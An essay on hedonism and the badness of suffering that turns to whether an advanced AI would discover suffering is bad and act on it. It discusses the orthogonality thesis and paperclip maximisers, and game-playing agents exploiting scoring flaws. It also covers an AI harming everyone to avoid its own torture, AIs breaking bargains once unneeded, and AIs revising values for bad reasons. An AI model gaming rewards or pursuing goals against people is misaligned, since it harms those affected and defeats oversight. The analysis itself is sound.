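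"Reunion" is about two people who promised each other unending love before tragic circumstances forced them apart. They spent a decade searching and recently gave up, each thinking the other must have died. Everyone is now about to enter a machine, and you know that these two are in separate queues a few kilometres apart. If you say nothing, each will have a blissful reunion within minutes, with a virtual version of the other. If only experience matters, silence looks like the better choice. Gloor thinks even people who would gladly enter a machine themselves might hesitate to make that choice for somebody else.

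Gloor claims only that staying outside the machine or telling the couple is defensible, not that entering the machine is a mistake. He told one reader that a year earlier he would have entered it without hesitation, because specific relationships were then only a small part of his identity. Pleasure presumably felt the same to him a year later, but he had more to lose by entering. He compares refusing to enter to turning down the best job imaginable because your partner can't move to that country, which implies no complaint about the job.

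Hedonists have explanations for the reluctance to enter the machine. Rawlette thinks much of it is sensible caution, since a person inside cannot notice or respond to threats to their future welfare. If the machine were completely safe and nobody outside needed your help, she says, entering it would look a lot less crazy. A reader gave a similar account of the attachment to authenticity. Finding out that someone never really loved you is extremely painful, the reader suggested, so people come to dislike fakeness, even in stories where it cannot hurt them.

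Another reader objected that Gloor was begging the question, because his preferences count against hedonism only if they are reasonable, which hedonists deny. Gloor agreed, but said that telling other people they are mistaken about what they value is a strong claim, and that he had not seen a compelling description of the mistake he would be making.

The concession matters because Gloor had written that his own case was enough to disprove hedonism, provided he was not reasoning badly. It isn't enough, since hedonism could be true and Gloor wrong about his own good. But hedonists who appeal to introspection still have more to explain. They say that anyone who attends to a pleasure has the evidence, so they must explain why some careful people do this and remain unconvinced. The account of fakeness is a fair attempt to explain "Authenticity", but it does not explain why Gloor would turn down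 millions of years of happiness to avoid hard work, a choice in which nothing is fake. Evolutionary explanations of this kind also cast doubt on both sides, because wanting pleasure has obvious evolutionary advantages.

### Is suffering different?

The experience machine is a much harder example for Gloor if it produces agony. A reader asked him to imagine machines that inflict unbearable torture on as many sentient creatures as possible for long periods. A worse world is hard to imagine, and theories that leave out experience struggle to explain why it is so bad. Some victims might be incapable of having preferences that the torture could violate, and merely lacking resources or opportunities does not seem nearly as bad. The reader concluded that bad experience is at least central to what makes a life go badly, and that by symmetry good experience should be central to what makes it go well.

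The symmetry is the weak point, and another participant in the discussion replied that suffering and wellbeing might be dissimilar. Gloor answered that hedonism is appealing, but not to everyone, and suggested that pleasure may be valuable only to the degree that a person cares about it. People who camp on frozen mountain lakes probably don't get as much pleasure as they could, but they value the pleasure of having managed it more than cosier kinds.

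This doesn't answer the torture machine case, and another reader proposed a harder one. Your mind can enter a machine that spares you all pain, while your body carries on exactly as it would have, including your altruistic work. The reader thought refusing would be a serious moral mistake because it would make your future self suffer needlessly. Gloor replied that some people would still refuse, to avoid losing the real people they love. His reply is plausible if life outside the machine involves ordinary aches and disappointments, but much less plausible if it involves years of agony.

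In *Tranquilism* (2017), Gloor gives his own reasons for treating suffering and pleasure differently. He proposes that an experience is as good as it can be for the person having it if and only if it contains no craving for change. A craving is a felt need for the present experience to be different, such as a smoker's need for a cigarette or the urge to take off an uncomfortable shoe. On this view, stronger cravings make an experience worse. Pleasure is useful because it removes cravings, but a calm state without cravings is no worse than ecstasy.

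Suppose you are half asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable in bed. You learn that you could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life if you first walked through the cold for a minute, though you would remember none of it. Hedonism seems to imply that you should get up. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed, since nothing about your present experience bothers you. He reasons the same way about someone absorbed in eating potatoes. Pizza might have given them more pleasure, but while they are eating they do not feel that anything is missing.

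The forum post *An experiment for those who think the intrinsic value of pleasure is beyond doubt* proposes a test in which you play music you like, mute it after a while, and then switch back and forth between music and silence. Its author found the music enjoyable or gripping, but did not find that the experience got worse in the silence. Other listeners may report the opposite, and it would be hard to tell who had introspected badly.

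Introspection doesn't establish tranquilism either. Gloor allows that hedonists might accept most of his descriptions of experience and still hold that being a little happy is much worse than being very happy. He also admits that tranquilism has counterintuitive implications where people's goals are at stake, for instance about whether preventing a small amount of suffering could justify killing happy people who want to go on living. He therefore presents it as one part of an ethics in which goals can matter too. Tranquilism is still a coherent way to take suffering seriously while denying that more pleasure is always better.

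One can construct two readings of "suffering is bad" by analogy with those of "pleasure is good", though Gloor does not do so himself. On the weak reading, people who suffer want their experience to end or change, and more suffering is worse than less, other things being equal. On the strong reading, anyone who fails to care about all suffering is making a mistake, and nothing except suffering is bad in itself. These two readings are closer together than the two for pleasure. In the discussion under the music experiment, Gloor calls it uncontroversial that more suffering is worse, whereas "more is always better" belonged to the controversial reading of "pleasure is good". The difference is probably that suffering includes a desire for change, while contentment includes no desire for more. Introspection can reveal the desire for change, but it cannot establish whether finishing a marathon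 is worth the agony to the runner, or that a man whose wife secretly deceives him has suffered no misfortune.

One participant in that discussion, a former nihilist, thought suffering could support more than this. They had concluded that their despair as a nihilist was bad even while they believed that nothing was. Bartle (2022), in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, similarly argues that the state of being averse to one's pain while it lasts is bad, and would be bad even if everyone in the world denied it. Bartle does not think the bare sensation of pain is always bad, since a cyclist may enjoy a mild burning in the legs that becomes excruciating on a steeper hill.

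Bartle accepts that evolution gave people this aversion, but argues that this does not discredit the belief that the state is bad. Evolution shapes many moral beliefs through emotions. Disgust, for example, leads people to condemn incest even in imaginary cases where it harms nobody. People in pain, by contrast, judge something already present in their minds, with no emotion in between to mislead them. Bartle also imagines aliens who evolved to be indifferent to pain. If someone altered their nervous systems so that they felt what a human feels during electrocution, this would seem to harm them despite their evolutionary history.

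The intuition about the aliens is hard to resist, but Gloor could share it, because the altered aliens would desperately want the experience to stop. The intuition supports the view that this state is bad for whoever is in it, but it doesn't show whether a bystander who feels nothing has any reason to turn off the current.

### From my pain to everyone's

Rawlette believes that the bystander does have a reason, and her argument starts from how pain feels. When she is in pain, it seems to her that the pain gives other people a reason too, and that anyone who can help ought to. Many people will recognise this, but they may only be noticing how much they want help. If so, they are making the mistake Gloor attributes to hedonists, of treating an attitude to an experience as part of the experience.

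She also argues that the badness of pain contains no reference to particular people or actions. Children feel pain long before they understand what an action is, and only later learn that other people's actions can cause or relieve it just as their own can. This argument is hard to reconcile with her report of how pain feels, since a feeling that refers to nobody can hardly include a demand on everybody. And if the feeling includes nothing about who should respond, it supports "everyone has a reason" no more than "only the sufferer has a reason".

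Rawlette's remaining argument is that the link between me now and me next year is too slight to justify caring about my own future pain while ignoring a stranger's. But this assumes that my future pain gives me a reason to act now. Carlsmith notes that hedonism could lead instead to an egoism of the moment, on which each momentary self should seek only its own satisfaction. Someone who accepts her theory of identity could conclude that they have no reason to prevent next year's toothache. Few people would welcome that conclusion, but they can't refute it by attending to today's toothache, because they are acquainted only with the pain they are having.

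Bartle, a hedonist and realist, thinks people grasp impartiality by reason, in an almost mathematical way, rather than by introspection. This may be the better defence, but Sinhababu could not adopt it without giving up his claim that introspection is the only independent source of moral knowledge. Bartle's approach also lets others appeal to reason to defend values besides pleasure.

Gloor regards concern for other people's experiences as something a person adopts. He distinguishes personal hedonists, who want pleasure for themselves and may not care about maximising anyone else's, from people who make hedonism their form of altruism. He expects altruistic hedonists who are anti-realists to hesitate before overriding other people's strongest convictions. They could still act on hedonism where people have no settled goals, or when deciding whether to create new happy beings. In the discussion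 under the music experiment, Gloor said his own goals were to be a good husband and to reduce suffering, while cooperating with people who have different goals where that takes little effort.

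## Would an advanced AI discover that suffering is bad and act on it?

If anyone who has been in pain can observe that pain is bad, a machine far more intelligent than people could presumably discover this too. Some writers on artificial intelligence hope that such a machine would then want to prevent suffering, even if its makers had given it a quite different aim.

The main reason to doubt this is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His best-known example is a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans, whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe and which turns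 all matter, including people, into paperclips. The thesis implies that the machine's intelligence would not stop it from having this goal, but not that anyone is likely to build such a machine.

People who think suffering is objectively bad can object that the paperclip machine is missing something. A being that got chemistry badly wrong would not be very intelligent, and on their view a being that saw nothing wrong with agony would also be mistaken about a fact. But it takes five claims to get from there to a machine that prevents suffering:

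1. Suffering is objectively bad.
2. An AI could learn that it is.
3. Learning this would change the AI's final goals.
4. The change would cover other beings' suffering as well as its own.
5. Nothing in the AI's design would prevent the change.

Rawlette and Sinhababu argue that suffering is objectively bad. Other people defend the remaining steps of the argument, mostly on blogs and forums.

### Could a machine without feelings know?

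In Qualia Computing's *Is the Orthogonality Thesis Defensible* (2019), a short exchange between two people on a blog about consciousness, Ari Astra assumes valence realism and suggests that general intelligence may require consciousness. Astra argues that evolution, an enormous search process, would hardly have produced anything as extravagant as unified conscious experience if unconscious brains could have been just as flexible. If general intelligence does require consciousness, any AI that could rival people would have feelings of its own and would know pain at first hand.

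This is weak evidence about machines. Natural selection can only modify existing bodies, so its solution to a problem may be one of many. Engineers, for example, built aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings as birds do. Astra admits that unconscious general intelligence might be possible but beyond what evolution could produce, and treats the question as open.

An unconscious AI seems poorly placed to learn what hedonists say people learn from pain. The essay *Will sentience make AI's morality better* illustrates this with MaryBot, which Daniel Ince-Cushman adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. MaryBot has absorbed every textbook on the brain and can predict how someone in pain will behave, but it has never felt anything. The essay suggests that MaryBot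 would probably regard people's preference for happiness over suffering like a preference for red over green, as a fact about people with no further meaning. People born unable to feel pain are a partial comparison, since they can understand other people's pain intellectually but often underestimate it.

Rawlette thinks people get the concept of badness from unpleasant feelings, so on her theory MaryBot would lack that concept. But it could still know a good deal about which things are bad. Someone blind from birth can learn from other people and from instruments that ripe tomatoes are red. MaryBot could similarly learn from reports and brain scans which experiences have the quality that people call bad, and might become better than people at identifying them. Michele Campolo, an independent researcher who works on how to make AI behave ethically, suggests that an unconscious AI that was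 good enough at engineering could also build a conscious one and ask it what suffering is like.

So an AI without feelings probably wouldn't stay ignorant for long, but it would lack the evidence that hedonists consider special. MaryBot could not confirm by introspection that pain is bad, so it would have to judge Rawlette's definition of "bad" by the arguments for it, like Carlsmith's Wendell in his bath.

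### Knowing without caring

Suppose the AI does learn that suffering is bad. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be able to reconsider whether its goals are sensible, since humans can. Peter Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that moral learning and other kinds of learning may depend on each other. If he is right, an AI would probably become sensitive to moral considerations as it became very capable.

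Leonard Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that these arguments don't address what the orthogonality thesis claims. The thesis separates intelligence from goals, so it allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning and might write excellent ethics papers. A machine that wants only paperclips would be able to revise its goal but would not want to, because adopting the conclusions of its own ethics papers would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

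People do change their deepest aims, but Dung gives two explanations of why a machine might not. The first is that a human's real final goals are drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This seems a poor fit for the goals people argue about. Someone who gives up a career in banking to run an animal shelter has changed a final goal in any ordinary sense, and Dung's claim becomes hard to test if every such change is redescribed as a new way of serving an old drive. The second explanation, that an AI's goals come from a part of its training that has little to do with its reasoning, is more promising.

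Olle Häggström gives a stricter argument that a superintelligence would be moral. He adds the premise of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, internalism seems to guarantee that it would be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, though Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

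Many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung grants Häggström the stronger version, on which moral judgments motivate by definition, and argues that it still doesn't help. A professor of ethics might give good moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that the professor's "ought" is not a genuine moral judgment because it lacks the required connection to motivation. Likewise, a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not be making a sincere moral judgment, but strong internalism doesn't rule out such a machine.

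On the internalist's own account, a machine that makes no genuine moral judgments lacks the motivation that such judgments require. A realist might insist that the machine is missing some knowledge, and so is not superintelligent. But it could have that knowledge only if it already cared, so the knowledge cannot explain how it would come to care.

Another argument uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mild one on Wednesday. One moral realist on the EA Forum, who puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis near 50 per cent, argues that a fully rational person would lose this indifference, and that a vastly intelligent machine would similarly see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. But the man makes no factual mistake. He knows that Tuesday's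 operation will hurt more and that he will be the one it hurts. If he is irrational, more information and quicker thinking might never correct it, so the example fits the orthogonality thesis rather well.

The same critic observes that a superintelligence would have to know calculus, and asks why it would grasp mathematical truths but miss moral ones. One difference is that an AI making paperclips would need correct calculus to run its factories, but could make just as many paperclips while being wrong about whether agony matters.

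Astra connects intelligence to caring more directly, suggesting that all minds ultimately care about valence, that those that think they care about anything else are confused, and that smarter minds will get over this confusion. This is close to the claim that pleasure is everyone's real goal. Gloor's reply to that claim, that he has thought about the matter carefully and still wants other things, applies here too.

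In the same Qualia Computing exchange, Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute says he expects that arbitrary AIs would be much more likely to coordinate around good experiences than around paperclips. His reason does not depend on anyone discovering a moral truth. He thinks that if valence is real, it is a Schelling point, an option that people or machines can settle on without discussion because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the central station, each expecting the other to think of it.

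But the friends go to the station because they already want to meet. A machine that wanted paperclips might agree to promote pleasure as part of a bargain, but it would have no reason to keep the bargain once it no longer needed the other parties. Johnson himself expects competition for resources even among agents who all want what is best for conscious beings, with some believing that the computation a mind performs is what matters and others believing that the physical material performing it is.

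### Its own pain or everyone's

A conscious AI would at least have a motive to avoid its own suffering. Rawlette's example of the leprosy patients suggests that pain motivates whoever feels it, whatever their other aims. It does not suggest that knowing about a stranger's pain motivates anyone, and what matters to people living alongside a powerful AI is whether their pain would motivate it.

Astra relies on open individualism, the view that there is only one subject of experience, so that all conscious beings are in some sense the same person. Astra argues that because smart humans have arrived at this view, smarter AIs probably will too, and that they will then look after all sentient beings as they would themselves. Astra compares this to the wider awareness that some people report on psychedelic drugs. But many smart humans have considered open individualism and rejected it. Johnson takes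 seriously the possibility that it is true, but still expects agents with rival theories of identity to exist for the foreseeable future.

Campolo tries to do without any theory of identity in *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally* (2025). He asks readers to imagine that they will soon suffer terribly unless they press a button. He then supposes that the button instead spares an unidentified stranger, and that readers will feel no guilt or pangs of empathy after refusing to press it. Campolo expects most readers to press the button both times. They are not in pain when they decide, so he thinks they must be reasoning from what they know suffering is like. He thinks a rational machine could reason the same way.

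The example removes the emotions a reader would have afterwards, but the reader still grew up among other people and probably already cares about strangers. One critic told Campolo that he was trying to get altruism out of logic and evidence alone, and that an AI that learned from torture that suffering is bad *for it* might exterminate everyone else to make sure it was never tortured again. A commenter on the MaryBot essay similarly worried that an AI with feelings might put its own suffering, or that of its kin, above everyone else's, as almost all animals do. People might then be worse off than with a machine that felt nothing.

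### What the machine's design allows

Dung's best evidence for the orthogonality thesis is the way engineers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward, and training strengthens whatever earned more of it. Engineers can choose almost anything to reward. Game-playing programs have become superhumanly good at collecting points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by going round in circles forever, and their goal remained just as pointless as their skill grew.

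This evidence has limits, some of which Dung points out. Perhaps only certain rewards can produce a machine that handles a wide range of real-world tasks, and other training methods may work differently. A trained system's goal is also probably not just its reward, since natural selection did not produce people who want only descendants. The realist on the EA Forum similarly argues that engineers cannot simply write a goal such as making paperclips into an AI. If so, they cannot reliably give it a good goal either, and goals that nobody chose could be just as indifferent to suffering.

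Campolo's work shows how much an AI's response to suffering would depend on its design. He argues, partly through a wager, that an AI unsure whether anything matters should act as if suffering does, because if nothing matters it loses nothing important. But a machine designed to make paperclips would lose paperclips, and its goal was never to do what is important. In *From nothing to important actions* (April 2026), Campolo therefore restricts his prediction to agents whose reasoning about what matters, on any topic, can influence what they do. He says that a machine might recognise that something matters more than paperclips and still keep making them, if its reasoning could affect its behaviour only when it was about paperclips.

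With that restriction, his prediction is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Some possible minds would come to care about suffering through reflection and others would not, and their builders' choices would help determine which kind exists. Johnson also says that how people build an AI will influence what it wants, but he presents this as a problem for the thesis.

### If Gloor is right, and if Rawlette is

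Gloor's post on hedonism does not mention AI, so its implications for machines are an inference. Most obviously, if suffering is not objectively bad in the sense hedonists intend, a superintelligence could not discover that it is. His objection about causes also bears on whether a machine would act on such a discovery. If people care about pleasure because of their own psychology, a machine with a different psychology could follow the same reasoning without coming to care about pleasure.

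But anti-realism does not establish the orthogonality thesis. Even without objective moral facts to discover, every advanced AI might come to care about suffering, perhaps because its makers wanted it to or because useful minds need something like empathy.

The thesis would also be in little danger if Rawlette is right. On her account, "pain is bad" means that pain has a certain felt quality. An AI that learned this would have learned how pain feels, or at least that it feels a certain way. Torturers already know that, and it doesn't stop them. Because her definition equates the badness of pain with how it feels, a machine could discover that badness fairly easily, but the discovery would give it little new to act on. If goodness is instead something over and above the feeling, a machine might need a special faculty to detect it, and would still need a reason to care about it.

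### What agreement among AIs would show

Carlsmith notes that one version of hedonism plausibly predicts something about the moral views of aliens and superintelligent machines. On this version, people can somehow detect a goodness that is not part of the natural world, and this goodness helps explain what they believe. Other minds with the same ability should detect it too. Carlsmith counts this against the theory, because science doesn't recognize such an influence on beliefs. But the prediction also offers a way to test the theory, and few theories of value can be tested. If the ability comes with having feelings, though, the prediction covers only machines that feel, and nobody knows how to tell which machines do.

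Gloor instead imagines using a superintelligent AI as an adviser. Elsewhere in his sequence, he describes his favourite setting for working out one's values, such as a cosy mansion on a lake with an AI adviser that knows every school of philosophy. It could help you find out what you would value if you had read Parfit or Peter Singer after the blog LessWrong rather than before it, or study where other people's reflection ended up. You would still decide what to value. Gloor's test of realism is whether people agree after reflecting this way, not what the adviser thinks. The adviser should be as neutral about values as possible, though Gloor admits it could not be entirely neutral, because nobody can do philosophy without some prior commitments about how to do it.

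For *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you* (April 2026), Campolo asked several language models, including versions of Gemini 3 and Grok 4, whether anything matters, usually after telling them to reason impartially from evidence. In 20 to 30 exchanges, the answers tended to be that some things do matter, including suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. The answers were more nihilistic or existentialist when he asked only "Does anything matter?"

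Campolo doubts that the models were only repeating what companies had trained them to say, partly because one model with so few restrictions that it would explain how to build a bomb gave much the same answers. That is a fair point about company training, but all of these models had learned from human writing, which is full of people saying that suffering is bad. They may therefore agree because they learned from similar material. When Campolo later put a similar question to Claude Sonnet 4.6, its answer included both an argument much like Rawlette's, that pain is bad because of how it feels, and an objection much like Gloor's, that introspection reveals only what motivates us.

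Campolo has proposed a better experiment, in which researchers would train a model on text without ethical philosophy or politics, teach it to reason using other kinds of problems, and only then ask it what matters. The text would still include novels, medical advice and letters of complaint, from which the model could learn how people feel about pain. If such a model concluded that suffering matters, the result would be interesting, but it would be stronger evidence if the model had learned very little from humans.

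Disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because hedonists could say that an unconscious AI had never had the relevant evidence. Campolo accepts that his view would lose support if AIs never behaved morally without being told to, but he does not count their behaviour so far against it, because he thinks researchers have made little progress towards conscious AI.

An AI might also change its values for bad reasons. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider how an AI might respond to the argument that natural selection shaped human values without regard to whether they are true. They compare this to learning that you once took a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you would no longer have any reason to hold it. They warn that AIs could alter their values in response to such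 arguments whether or not the arguments are sound. A machine built to relieve suffering might decide that humans would think pain is bad whether or not it is, and stop trying to relieve it. This supports the idea that reflection could change an AI's goals, but doesn't show that the change would be for the better.

Dale and Saad's list of aims that engineers might give an AI includes acting on whatever values the true moral theory endorses. This aim would suit a hedonist who was confident that the AI would find hedonism. But if Gloor is right that morality is under-defined, the AI might find several defensible theories that disagree about whether to put Phoebe in the experience machine, and its makers would have to tell it how to proceed.
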